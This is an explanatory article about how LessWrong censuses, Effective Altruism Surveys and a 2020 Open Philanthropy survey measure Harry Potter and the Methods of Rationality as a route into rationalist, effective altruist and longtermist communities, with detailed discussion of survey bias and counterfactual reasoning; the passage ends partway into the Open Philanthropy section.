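# What surveys show about Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality as a route into LessWrong, effective altruism and longtermist work

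## The book, the communities and the questions surveys ask

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a fan novel set in the world of J. K. Rowling's books. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, wrote it and published it free online in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and about 660,000 words. Both admirers and critics often credit it with drawing people into the rationalist community around the website LessWrong, the effective altruism movement, and work on the risks of AI, which all overlap.

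The claim that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a route into LessWrong, effective altruism and longtermist work can mean that people in these communities have read the book, that they arrived through it, or that they would not have come without it. The relevant surveys are the censuses of LessWrong readers run by the site's users, the Effective Altruism Surveys, and a 2020 survey by the funder Open Philanthropy of people doing or considering work on the long-run future.

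### The book and its signposts

In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt Petunia has married an Oxford professor, and they raise Harry on science and science fiction. When he learns he is a wizard, he starts testing magic by experiment. Several chapters, such as "The Fundamental Attribution Error" and "Positive Bias", take their titles from psychology.

In *Hero Licensing*, an invented conversation set in 2010, Yudkowsky (2017) explained why he wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He was making very slow progress on a nonfiction book about rationality, and he began something else in his off hours to find out whether he had slowed down in general or only on that book. The fan fiction came quickly. Another reason was his complaint that authors give their "genius" characters surface marks of cleverness, such as a long list of languages, but seldom good judgement. He also wanted to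 teach, and feared that two years of blogging had passed on too little real skill. He hoped that a story could convey the experience of trying to think well, whereas nonfiction conveys facts.

He wrote most of that dialogue in 2014, when the book was already famous, so hindsight may have shaped his account. But an early author's note gives the same first reason, that he had bogged down on a book and wanted writing to be fun again. A reader copied the note into a discussion thread on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for LessWrong. In Vice's *The Harry Potter Fan Fiction Author* (2015), he said he chose Harry Potter because he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction when the plot came to him, and because many potential readers would already know the setting.

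404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* describes the book as "written explicitly as a recruiting tool", though it quotes no statement of Yudkowsky's to that effect. The claim goes further than his own account, but it is not far-fetched. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he turned to teaching rationality because his research on AI safety was going too slowly and he wanted a culture that would find and train new researchers.

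Yudkowsky pointed readers towards LessWrong and related work in several places. He first published the story on FanFiction.Net under the pen name "Less Wrong". His preface there sent readers to hpmor.com for, among other things, instructions on how to learn everything the main character knows and job openings at a related nonprofit. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an article on the fan-written wiki Fanlore, reproduces the preface and an author's note. In the note, he asked readers to spread the story by blog, tweet and word of mouth, and then to visit LessWrong and read the Sequences, his long series of essays. He repeated the advice on *More Info*, the information page of hpmor.com, and suggested starting with the sequence *How to Actually Change Your Mind*.

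Some people also read HPMOR because they were already on LessWrong. On the page *How can we think better on purpose?*, the site's team recommends the novel to users as a story that makes the concepts more vivid.

### The communities and the funder

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing in 2006 about how to hold truer beliefs despite the known flaws of human reasoning. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a new site where any user with enough votes could publish, and brought his old posts with him. The original About page described the site as "devoted to refining the art of human rationality", though its users have always discussed AI a great deal too. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, while HPMOR was coming out, and then fell. According to LessWrong's own short history, some users had pronounced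 the site dead by 2016, and a team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017. The dates alone don't show whether people came to the site because of the novel or for the essays.

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money or careers, and to act on the answer. It took shape around 2010, partly among philosophers in Oxford and partly among people interested in comparing charities, and LessWrong readers were among its early members. Some members give to malaria charities, some campaign against factory farming, and some work on preventing global catastrophes. Many hold a view called longtermism, which says that the far future matters so much, and depends enough on present choices, that improving it should be a leading moral priority. Longtermist work is work people choose for that reason, mostly on AI risk,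 biosecurity (the prevention of engineered or natural pandemics) and building the community itself.

These populations overlap only partly. Many effective altruists never visit LessWrong, and many of its readers have no interest in charity, so a figure for one group does not necessarily apply to another.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion and had supported AI safety since 2015. Writers still usually use the older name when discussing the 2020 survey.

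In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to effective altruist projects, gave $28,000 towards handing out copies of HPMOR to winners of mathematics olympiads. According to 404 Media, the fund argued in writing that a substantial number of the community's top people had joined because of the book, and had also credited it with much of their approach to the long-term future. To check these claims, a survey would need separate questions about whether the book led people to join and whether it shaped their thinking about the long-term future.

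### One reader, four questions

Maya is an invented reader whose friend tells her in 2012 to read HPMOR. She enjoys it, follows the author's advice to visit LessWrong, and reads the site for a year. A post there introduces her to effective altruism. She joins a local group, and in 2019 she takes a job at an AI safety organisation. Researchers studying the book's influence could ask her any of the following questions.

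| Question | Maya's answer | What researchers count for HPMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Have you read HPMOR? | Yes | One reader |
| What led you to the LessWrong site? (referral question) | HPMOR | One arrival |
| Where did you first hear of effective altruism? (first-heard question) | LessWrong | Nothing |
| Which things were important in getting you involved? (involvement question, several answers allowed) | HPMOR, LessWrong, the local group | One mention out of three |

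The broadest question asks only whether someone has read the book. A man who had used LessWrong since 2009 and started the novel because the site recommends it would answer "yes", as Maya would, and so would someone who finished it and disliked it. But people who came through the book must have read at least some of it, so within one sample, the share who have done so is an upper limit on the share who came through HPMOR.

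Answers to a referral question depend heavily on the options listed. If Maya can tick only one and "a friend" is included, she could fairly choose that, since the friend started the chain. Her answer would show how she reached LessWrong in 2012, but not whether she went on to do anything about AI.

Maya's answer to the first-heard question would not mention the book, although without it she might never have seen the post. If the researchers had asked about effective altruism "or related ideas", she might have answered HPMOR. A low count for the book on this kind of question is therefore compatible with the book having started either many chains like hers or very few.

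The involvement question comes closest to what a funder wants to know, because it is about influence rather than the order of events. But each respondent decides what counts as "important" and can tick as many items as they like, so the percentages add up to more than a hundred. Maya, for example, gave three items full credit for one career. If 20 per cent of a sample ticked an item, it would not follow that the item was responsible for a fifth of the community.

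### From members back to readers

The share of a community's members who came through HPMOR doesn't show how likely the book was to bring its readers into the community. If *B* is the number of members who came through the book, *M* is the number of all members and *R* is the number of all the book's readers, a survey of the community estimates *B/M*. The chance that a reader becomes a member through the book is *B/R*, and calculating it requires knowing how many people read the book.

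Nobody knows how many people have read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Yudkowsky reported at least 15 million page views by the start of 2014 on one of the sites that carried the text. That would mean 150,000 readers if every visitor opened a hundred pages, or 1.5 million if the typical visitor stopped after chapter 10, as the preface advised anyone who still did not like the story to do. Rereading makes such estimates too high, while the e-book files, the podcast and the translations make them too low.

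In a hypothetical community of 10,000 where a tenth of members came through the book, 1,000 people joined that way. That is one reader in 150 if the book had 150,000 readers, and one in 1,500 if it had 1.5 million. The survey result is the same in both cases, although the share of readers who joined differs tenfold.

A donor thinking of printing copies needs the second fraction, but that alone wouldn't be enough. People who found HPMOR online chose to read hundreds of thousands of words of it, whereas a student who receives a free set as a prize may not read it.

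### Why the answers can mislead

Every survey of these communities relies on people who chose to take part. Those who fill in a long questionnaire about their community are likely to be its keener members, who may well be fonder of its best-known novel. Sending out invitations only partly solves this problem, because people still choose whether to reply, and the organisers' choice of whom to invite also affects the results.

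Survivorship distorts survey results because people who left, or who never joined, are missing from the sample. If Maya had lost interest in 2014, a 2020 survey would not have recorded her arrival through HPMOR. The direction of the error is hard to guess. A late survey understates the book's share of arrivals if its readers drift away sooner than people who came by other routes, and overstates it if they stay longer.

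Recall error is the gap between what happened and what a respondent remembers, often years later. People remember vivid experiences better, and a novel that took weeks to read is easier to recall than a link in somebody's comment. That would make respondents more likely to name HPMOR.

Embarrassment would lead respondents to understate the book's influence. In a 2025 book review excerpted on the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's page *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the blogger Scott Alexander described meeting MIT students who work on AI safety. When he asks them why in public, they mention their advisor, but in private they admit it was the fan fiction. This is one man's impression, not a count, and an anonymous form should draw franker answers than a conversation at a party. But it is a reason not to assume that every survey error overstates the book's influence.

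The last difficulty is that even if everybody replied and remembered perfectly, the surveys could not show whether a person would have arrived without the book. Maya's friend might already have been a LessWrong reader who, without the novel to recommend, would have sent her an essay from the site a month later. In that case HPMOR changed only the date of her arrival. Or she might be someone who would never have opened an essay on cognitive bias, and whom only a story could have reached. Her answers in the table would be the same in both cases, and Maya herself may not know which is true. When she ticks HPMOR as important, she is guessing what would have happened without it. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to offer the book to a random half of a group of people who had never heard of it, and count how many from each half had arrived years later.

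## How LessWrong readers say they found the site

Scott Alexander ran the first census of LessWrong readers in 2009, before HPMOR existed, and got 166 responses. By the second census, in late 2011, the book was nearly two years old, and respondents could give it as their answer when asked how they found the site.

*2011 Survey Results* (2011) reports that 196 of 1,090 respondents (18 per cent) found LessWrong through HPMOR. The two larger groups were the 302 people who had been there since the Overcoming Bias days and the 259 who had followed a link from a blog. Another 121 came through a friend and 96 through a search engine. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) reports that 262 respondents (22.1 per cent) came through HPMOR, almost as many as the 265 who had been there since Overcoming Bias.

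### The series from 2011 to 2023

Organisers repeated the question in 2013, 2014, 2016, 2022 and 2023. The table's last column leaves out people who had been there since Overcoming Bias.

| Census | People counted | HPMOR | Since Overcoming Bias | Blogs and other links | Friend | Search engine | HPMOR, without Overcoming Bias veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 196 (18.0%) | 27.7% | 23.8% | 11.1% | 8.8% | 25% |
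| 2012 | about 1,185 | 262 (22.1%) | 22.4% | 23.5% | 12.4% | not reported | 28% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 400 (24.4%) | 17.4% | 22.8% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 30% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 385 (25.6%) | 14.0% | 30.9% | 13.2% | 7.6% | 30% |
| 2016 | 2,053 | 542 (26.4%) | 8.3% | 36.0% | 12.9% | 6.4% | 29% |
| 2022 | 177 | 51 (28.8%) | 10.2% | 18.1% | 13.6% | 16.4% | 32% |
| 2023 | 523 | 149 (28.5%) | 7.8% | 25.8% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 31% |

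Up to 2014, the percentages are shares of everyone who took part, including the few who skipped the question. The 2012 census drew 1,195 responses, though its published percentages imply a base of about 1,185. From 2016, the percentages are shares of those who answered the question. The change of base matters most in 2016, when 3,083 people started the survey and about a thousand of them left this question blank. The book's share that year is 26.4 per cent of those who answered, but 17.6 per cent of all who started. The higher figure is the better guide, because several hundred of those who left the question blank had also skipped the one about their sex, so many had probably given up on a very long questionnaire.

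In 2011 more than a quarter of respondents could not have come through HPMOR, because they arrived before Yudkowsky wrote it. As that group's share shrinks, the share of every other route rises, even if newcomers keep arriving exactly as before. Leaving the early arrivals out removes this effect. In 2011 that leaves 1,090 − 302 = 788 people, of whom 196, or 25 per cent, named the book. In 2012 it leaves 1,185 − 265 = 920, of whom 262, or 28 per cent, did. The early arrivals' shrinking share therefore does not fully explain the rise between those two years, although chance alone could produce a gap of three or four points between samples of this size. From 2012 to 2023 the unadjusted share climbs from 22 to nearly 29 per cent, while the adjusted share shows little further rise, staying between 28 and 32 per cent.

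Whether HPMOR was the most common route in 2014 and 2016 depended on how the organisers grouped the others. In *2014 Survey Results*, links came first with 464 people and HPMOR second with 385. In 2016 the organisers split links into several options, with separate ones for Reddit, Hacker News, Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex and several other sites. HPMOR then came first with 542 people, while the general link option got 275 and all the link options together got 739. In 2023, HPMOR came first even when the two blog options are combined, with 149 people against 135.

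In the early years, though, HPMOR brought in far more people than any other single source. In 2011, 134 of the people who came through blogs named the blog, and the most common answer was Common Sense Atheism, with 18. In 2012, Common Sense Atheism and Hacker News each had 20 people, while HPMOR had 262. Slate Star Codex later became a major source too, with 241 people in 2016. In 2023, it and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, together had 85, more than half of HPMOR's total.

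The series has no referral figures between 2016 and 2022, so it misses the years just after the site's relaunch. A 2017 census got about 300 responses, but nobody had written up the results when a LessWrong user listed each year's turnout in *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey*. A 2020 census got 61 responses, according to *2022 Survey Results*.

The 2022 census included the question again, but only 177 people answered it. Even if they had been a random sample of readers, the book's true share could have been between about 22 and 35 per cent. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 25 to 32 per cent. Neither census can show that the share has changed since 2016.

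Organisers held further censuses in the winters of 2024–25 and 2025–26, but the referral figures here end with 2023. *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024) contains a public draft of the first. The plan for the second kept a section of seven questions on the basics of LessWrong use, which had included the referral question in 2023. That question may still have been cut, because the organiser was trying to reduce the census to about 70 questions.

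### Who filled in the censuses

The book's share rose by four points in 2012, but much of the sample had also changed since the 2011 census. The organiser estimated that the 2012 sample contained 500 people who had taken the previous census, 400 who had been around a year earlier but had not taken it, and 300 newcomers. About half of the respondents were lurkers, people who read the site without posting. About three-quarters of the lurkers had not taken the 2011 census, compared with about a quarter of those who had posted in the site's main section.

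The census missed some of the most committed people. The organiser knew people who had built much of their lives around the community but never took it, including one who spent her time in the LessWrong chat channel and another who mostly went to meetups. A separate count had found 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments each, but only about 600 people who had ever commented took the census. The other 800 or so had left or had not filled it in.

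The census figure for HPMOR could be too high or too low. People who know the community mainly in person may be more likely to have come through a friend, so missing them would make the book look more important. But the census also misses people who came to LessWrong after finishing the novel and soon left, which lowers the book's apparent share.

The 2016 census reached a different population from the 2014 one. Many users had moved to other sites by then, and the organisers tried to reach this "diaspora" as well as the people who remained. About 64 per cent of those who answered a question on their reading habits regularly read Slate Star Codex, and only 13 per cent regularly read LessWrong. Of those who said how often they commented on LessWrong, 85 per cent had not commented all year. Even so, the share who said they found the site through HPMOR hardly changed between the two surveys,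 which is some reason to think it doesn't depend on exactly where the organisers looked for respondents.

In 2023 the organiser asked people with a following among rationalists to share the census link, and watched for jumps in the number of responses. About three-quarters of respondents found the census on LessWrong, and 91 (17 per cent) came from Discord, a chat service. If some of those chat groups were full of HPMOR fans, the HPMOR share for that year is too high.

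### Arrivals after the last chapter

Each figure in the table describes the people reading the site at the time, regardless of when they arrived. Someone who came through HPMOR in 2011 and stayed would count again in 2023, so the book's high share in 2023 could come from readers who arrived while Yudkowsky was still publishing it.

To check this, the organiser of the 2023 census excluded everyone who had been in the community for more than five years. Of the remaining 302 people, 65 (21.5 per cent) had come through HPMOR, which was still the most common answer, ahead of Alexander's blog with 56. These people had arrived in about 2018 or later, so the book was still bringing in readers at least three years after its last chapter.

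By subtraction, 84 of the 221 people who had been around for more than five years (38 per cent) had come through HPMOR. The share among recent arrivals was a little over half that, a difference too large to put down to chance. The organiser guessed that Harry Potter fan fiction had already reached most of the people it could. The figures are compatible with that guess, but other routes had also grown. For example, 20 of the 21 people who came from an effective altruism site were recent arrivals.

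Without the 37 people who had been there since Overcoming Bias, the book's share of the older group is 84 of 184, or 46 per cent. The equivalent share in the censuses of 2013, 2014 and 2016 was about 30 per cent. People who came through HPMOR may have stayed longer than people who came by other routes, and so make up a growing share of those who remain. If so, later censuses overstate the book's share of all past arrivals. The evidence for this is weak, because the group is small and the organiser recruited it differently from the respondents of ten years earlier.

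Some respondents also answered loosely. Four people who reported being in the community for five years or less said they had been there since the Overcoming Bias days, which ended in 2009. The organiser suggested they may have meant that Overcoming Bias had recommended the site to them.

### Readers who came by another route

Many more LessWrong users have read HPMOR than found the site through it. In 2012, 659 respondents (55.7 per cent) had read all the chapters published so far, another 190 (16.1 per cent) had started it, and 219 (18.5 per cent) had never read it. Of the 849 who had read at least part of the book, at least 587 had found the site in some other way, since only 262 respondents had arrived through it.

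Some of them presumably read the novel because of LessWrong. The published results of the 2012 census include a note to the 18.5 per cent that the novel is very good, with directions for finding it. There is a similar note to the 8.4 per cent who had never heard of the Sequences, explaining that HPMOR's author wrote those too.

The proportions were similar in later surveys. In 2013, 912 respondents (55.7 per cent) had read all of the book published so far, and 400 had found LessWrong through it. In 2014, the figures were 897 (59.7 per cent) and 385. By 2016 the book was complete, and 1,103 respondents had read all of it, about 62 per cent of those who answered the question.

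The most widely read story in the 2016 census, ahead of HPMOR, was Orson Scott Card's science fiction novel *Ender's Game*, which 67 per cent had finished. About half had read *Three Worlds Collide*, a much shorter story by Yudkowsky, and a quarter had read *Friendship Is Optimal*, a piece of My Little Pony fan fiction about an artificial intelligence. Yet only 14 people in that census said that fiction other than HPMOR had led them to the site, so a story can be popular among LessWrong users without having brought many of them there.

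One can only guess why HPMOR is such an exception. The organiser of the 2023 census remembered finding LessWrong through one of Yudkowsky's author's notes, and wondered whether other writers had failed to include a link. But few of the notes turned out to mention the site, though Yudkowsky's pen name also pointed there. The organiser's other explanation was that the book was famous among fans of Harry Potter fan fiction, an audience that an economist's blog would never have reached. Some of that audience had no interest in the site, and a census of LessWrong readers would not count them. The organiser once went on a date with one such reader, a woman who had read HPMOR along with a lot of other fan fiction and didn't care about LessWrong.

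HPMOR is still popular among the people who do fill in the census. In 2022 the organiser asked them for their favourite book. Of the 113 who answered, 15 chose HPMOR and five chose the runner-up, Dan Simmons's *Hyperion*. This may be because the novel brought many of them to the site, or because its fans are more willing than other readers to answer a long survey about the community.

### Women and men

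The organiser of the 2012 census tested a vague impression that women were more likely than men to have found LessWrong through HPMOR. Women made up 14 per cent of those who came through HPMOR and about 10 per cent of all respondents. The organiser called the difference "pretty minor".

The gender difference looks larger when measured as the share of women and of men who came through HPMOR. Women made up 14 per cent of the 262 respondents who came through the book, which is about 37 women, or roughly 31 per cent of the 120 women in the census. About 225 of the 1,057 men came through it, or 21 per cent. These figures are calculated from rounded percentages, and rounding alone could put the figure for women anywhere from 29 to 32 per cent. If women and men had been equally likely to come through the book, a gap this wide would turn up by chance about one time in fifty.

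Women may have been more likely than men to come through the book because they had joined more recently, rather than because of a difference in taste. Fewer of them could then have been there since Overcoming Bias, which would raise the book's share among them. The organiser reported that women had been in the community for an average of 21 months and men for 39. Those averages cannot both be right, because about nine in ten respondents were men and the average for everyone was under 27 months. The published figures do not show how much of the gap comes from when people joined. Men still outnumbered women among those who came through the book, by about six to one.

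### How did they find HPMOR?

The answer "HPMOR" to the referral question leaves out how the person came across the book. In a comment on the 2013 census results, one LessWrong user described using HPMOR to get others to join, with the idea that anyone who finished it and wanted more should try the site. Like Maya, a person recruited this way could truthfully answer either "a friend" or "HPMOR".

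The count for HPMOR can also be too low. In 2013, two people named it when the organisers asked what had referred them, in a list made up mostly of blogs and websites. If they chose the option for a link, they are not among the 400 people counted for the book.

The organisers asked a follow-up question about blogs and published lists of the sites that had sent people. They published no such list for HPMOR, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 400 found the novel on a fan fiction site, with no connection to the community, and how many heard of it from someone who already read LessWrong.

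## How effective altruists say they first heard of the movement

The EA Survey is an open online survey of people who identify with effective altruism. It asks where they first heard of the movement, whereas the LessWrong censuses ask how people found that website. Respondents to the EA Survey choose one answer from a list that includes LessWrong but not HPMOR.

Anyone who came through the book therefore has to choose something else. Maya, for instance, would choose LessWrong. Someone who considers the novel the starting point might also choose LessWrong, because it was Yudkowsky's site, or might choose "book" or "other". Since 2019 the survey has invited everyone to comment on where exactly they heard of the movement, and respondents mention HPMOR in these comments.

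### LessWrong's share since 2014

The table compares LessWrong with the two sources that later overtook it. 80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives careers advice.

| EA Survey | LessWrong | Personal contact | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 34% | 16% (friends) | 5.5% |
| 2018 | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| 2019 | 9.6% | 14% | 9.6% |
| 2020 | about 8% | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| 2022 | outside the top three | 22.6% | 13.5% |
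| 2024 | 6–7% (estimate) | 17.9% | 15.8% |

LessWrong was the most common answer in 2014. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, 255 of the 813 people who considered themselves effective altruists chose it. The next most common answer was a friend, with 119. LessWrong's share was 31 per cent, or 34 per cent without the 68 people who skipped the question. Later comparisons between years put the figure at 39 per cent, which fits the data if one also leaves out the 92 people who answered "other".

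In the 2017 survey, LessWrong had fallen to second place, behind personal contact. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford also grouped that year's respondents by the year they joined. LessWrong was among the top three sources for people who joined between 2009 and 2015, but it was not in the top five for those who joined in 2016.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed the later surveys. LessWrong's share was 12 per cent in 2018 and 9.6 per cent in 2019, though changes to the list of answers make those two years hard to compare exactly. *EA Survey 2020* reports that the share then fell by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, found it still declining, both from survey to survey and from older cohorts to newer ones.

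The latest survey is from 2024, and Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises some of its results. In that survey, 7.7 per cent of men and 3.6 per cent of women had first heard of the movement from LessWrong. The gaps between men and women on other answers imply about three men for every woman, which would put the overall figure between 6 and 7 per cent. LessWrong was mainly a route in for people who joined in the early years. In the newest cohort, a quarter had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours.

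Few people now first hear of effective altruism through LessWrong, but a larger share credit it when asked what helped them get more involved, a question that allows several answers. In 2014, 316 people, about 40 per cent of the sample, named the site, more than named any other source. The share fell to around 20 per cent by 2017 and has stayed there since. HPMOR is missing from the published answers to this question too, so there is no way to tell how many of these respondents had the novel in mind.

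### What people wrote in the comments

The most detailed evidence on HPMOR comes from 2019, when 2,137 people answered a survey question about how they first heard of effective altruism. About 205 chose LessWrong, and 58 of those added a comment. Moss reported in *EA Survey 2019* that 14 of the 58 comments (24 per cent) mentioned HPMOR, more than mentioned anything else. In-person events and local groups had about eight mentions each, and Slate Star Codex and 80,000 Hours had about two each.

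One of the 44 people who commented after choosing GiveWell also named HPMOR. Half of the 139 comments from people who chose "book" mentioned the philosopher Peter Singer, and about a third mentioned William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement. Moss did not list HPMOR among the titles for that group, although one or two mentions could have been too few to list.

These are counts of mentions, which are a loose measure. The researchers put each comment under every heading that fitted. A comment that a friend had recommended a book counted for both the friend and the book, and a comment from someone who could not decide between two websites counted for both sites. The 14 people mentioned HPMOR when explaining how they had heard of effective altruism. Some may have meant that it led them to LessWrong, and others that they first came across the ideas in HPMOR.

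HPMOR came up again in 2020 in comments from people who had chosen LessWrong, as Open Philanthropy noted when comparing that survey with its own. Sleegers and Moss found that among people who chose "book, article, or blog post" in 2022, only Singer's books and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* were mentioned more often. In 2024, 111 people who chose that category named a particular book. Five named HPMOR and 33 named *Doing Good Better*. Five is an undercount, because other respondents mentioned the novel after choosing LessWrong.

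### How many people came through the book?

If the 58 people who commented in 2019 were typical of the 205 who chose LessWrong, then HPMOR played a part in how about 49 of the 205 (24 per cent) heard of effective altruism. That is roughly 2.3 per cent of everyone who answered the question. Counting only the people who named the book, 14 under LessWrong and one under GiveWell, gives 0.7 per cent.

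Even if the 58 comments were a random sample, there are so few that the true proportion could be anywhere from about 15 to 37 per cent. That would be between 31 and 75 people, or 1.4 to 3.5 per cent of the survey sample.

The respondents who left comments were probably not a random sample, though. Moss noticed that people were more likely to comment when they had something obvious to specify, such as the title of a book or podcast. Nearly everyone who chose "podcast" left a comment, as did about two-thirds of those who chose a personal contact, compared with 28 per cent of those who chose LessWrong. In reply to a reader, Moss suggested that people who had just come across effective altruism on the forum had little to add, whereas those who had come through an event or HPMOR had something to specify. That would inflate the book's share of the comments.

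If HPMOR readers were twice as likely as the others to comment, the 14 comments would represent about 28 people, or 1.3 per cent of the sample. If they were three times as likely, the comments would represent about 20 people, or 0.9 per cent.

The estimate may also be too low, because the question was about effective altruism and someone like Maya had no particular reason to explain how she had found LessWrong. The censuses asked LessWrong readers how they had found the site, and in most years about a quarter of them named HPMOR. The 24 per cent in the EA Survey comments is close to this, but the agreement may be luck, since some people who came through the book would have left it out and others were unusually keen to mention it.

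The estimate also misses people who reached effective altruism from HPMOR without going through LessWrong. A reader of the novel might have first heard of effective altruism through Slate Star Codex or from a friend made at a meetup, and would then have chosen one of those answers. But even if all 205 people had found LessWrong because of HPMOR, the route through that site would account for less than a tenth of the sample.

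The same method gives a lower figure for 2024. If 24 per cent of the people who chose LessWrong that year had come through the book, they would make up about 1.6 per cent of the sample. Another five people named the book itself.

### The survey's own channels

These percentages depend on who received the survey. In 2014 the organisers shared it on LessWrong, in Facebook groups and through several mailing lists, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. It did not appear on the websites of GiveWell, 80,000 Hours or Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. At least 288 of the 813 effective altruists in the sample reached the survey through the link posted on LessWrong.

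Hurford and colleagues accepted that this might have inflated LessWrong's numbers. But they noted that LessWrong came second in a separate survey 80,000 Hours had run of its own members, behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford organisation. That is good evidence that the site was a leading source of new members, but it does not confirm that it brought in a third of them. The 2014 report compares people who arrived through different links on age, sex, diet and favoured causes, but not on where they had first heard of the movement, which would have been the most useful comparison here.

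The argument came up again with the 2017 results. One reader of Mulcahy and colleagues objected that a survey distributed through LessWrong will reach many people who heard of the movement through LessWrong. Someone from 80,000 Hours agreed, saying the organisation had mentioned the survey only briefly, at the end of one newsletter. Heavier promotion, they said, could have more than doubled the number of responses and tilted them towards people who had come through 80,000 Hours.

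Mulcahy and colleagues had one outside check on their survey. The movement's main Facebook group asked everyone who joined how they had heard of effective altruism, and its moderators collected 100 of the answers in late 2017. These closely matched the answers of 406 survey respondents who belonged to the group and had joined the movement in 2016 or 2017. This suggests that people answer much the same way in a survey as they do elsewhere. But both sets of people were recent arrivals who used Facebook, so the match is only weak evidence of whether the survey had the right number of LessWrong users.

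A more direct test came in 2020, when a quarter of respondents had reached the survey through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded them, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours dropped from 12.8 to about 8 per cent. It follows that about 27 per cent of the people 80,000 Hours had sent named it as their first source, more than three times the share among everyone else.

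Rethink Priorities rightly called this an extreme over-correction. People who discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours are likely to keep reading its newsletter and find the survey there, so removing them removes many genuine cases. The true figure probably lies between the two. The 2024 survey gave a similar result for the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose share fell from 8.4 to 4.6 per cent without the people who had reached the survey through the blog.

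The 2020 ratio can be applied to 2014 to illustrate how much the link on LessWrong's own site might have contributed to its early lead. If the 288 people who used that link were 3.4 times as likely as the other respondents to name LessWrong, then about 17 per cent of the others named it, compared with 31 per cent of the whole sample. At 17 per cent, LessWrong would still have been one of the biggest sources, but it might no longer have been ahead of friends. This is only an illustration, since the ratio for a forum in 2014 could have been quite different from the ratio for a careers organisation in 2020.

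The survey's recruitment later shifted away from LessWrong. In 2022 the largest source of respondents was the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site, followed by 80,000 Hours. Part of LessWrong's apparent decline since 2014 may therefore be because the survey reached fewer of its users. One reader of the 2022 results guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that many LessWrong users had a low opinion of the movement's official spaces and spent less time in the places that advertised the survey. If the 2019 survey also missed many such people, its estimate of 2.3 per cent for HPMOR is too low as well.

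### Why LessWrong's share fell

A source's share can fall even if it brings in as many people as before. In the 2018 sample, the number of people who had first heard of effective altruism in a given year rose from a little over 200 in the early years to 700 in 2017. If LessWrong had brought in 70 people both in a year with 200 arrivals and in a year with 700, its share would have dropped from 35 to 10 per cent.

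Other routes grew. Of those who joined in 2020, 15 per cent came through podcasts, and most of these were listeners to the American writer Sam Harris. A commenter on the 2022 results stressed funding, saying that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on growing the longtermist part of the community and 80,000 Hours had spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022 alone. LessWrong had no comparable campaign to bring people into effective altruism.

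Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* looked at numbers of people as well as shares, and found that arrivals through LessWrong had fallen since 2015 while those from most other sources rose. Growth elsewhere therefore only partly explains LessWrong's falling share. Yudkowsky finished HPMOR in 2015, which may have contributed to the fall. But LessWrong was already in decline by then, and more people began finding effective altruism through Slate Star Codex at about the same time, so the timing fits these other explanations just as well.

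Differences in who stayed in the movement could distort the comparison between cohorts. If people who came through LessWrong left sooner than others, the site's decline as a route into the movement was steeper than it looks. Moss thought it unlikely that where people first heard of the movement would have much effect on whether they stayed. His view has some support from 2019, when people who had come through LessWrong were about as likely as others to be highly engaged.

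Yet many of these people do seem to have disappeared from the surveys. The number of respondents who chose LessWrong fell by about half, from about 310 in 2018 to about 150 in 2020, while the number answering the question fell by only a quarter. Someone who first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong should give the same answer every time, so newcomers from other sources cannot reduce this number. Some of these people must have left the movement, stopped taking the survey or, perhaps, switched to one of the options added in 2019.

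### Supporters of work on AI

In the 2018 survey, 26 per cent of people who cared most about AI and the long-run future had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 12 per cent of the whole sample. Supporters of work on global poverty were less likely than the whole sample to have first heard of it there, but the difference was smaller.

If the proportion of HPMOR mentions in the 2019 comments applied to both groups, the book would have played a part for about 6 per cent of the AI and long-term supporters and 3 per cent of respondents overall. The gap could be wider, because people who came to LessWrong through Yudkowsky's fiction may have been more receptive to his views on AI than those who came for other reasons. Moss did not split the comments by cause, so this cannot be checked from the survey.

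## What people in longtermist work credited in 2020

From September to November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people it expected to do valuable longtermist work, asking what had led them towards it. Participation was by invitation only, whereas anyone could take the EA Survey. Eli Rose, a program associate at the funder, analysed the answers and published them in a series of forum posts, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021). Rose explained that the survey was meant to help Open Philanthropy decide which ways of recruiting and supporting such people deserved grants.

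### An invited sample

Advisers in fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and community building recommended most of the people. Open Philanthropy's rough standard was that an adviser should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see the person magically barred from the field. Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grantmaking in this area, then applied her own judgement and her colleagues' opinions to the list. Some advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged as a possible source of bias.

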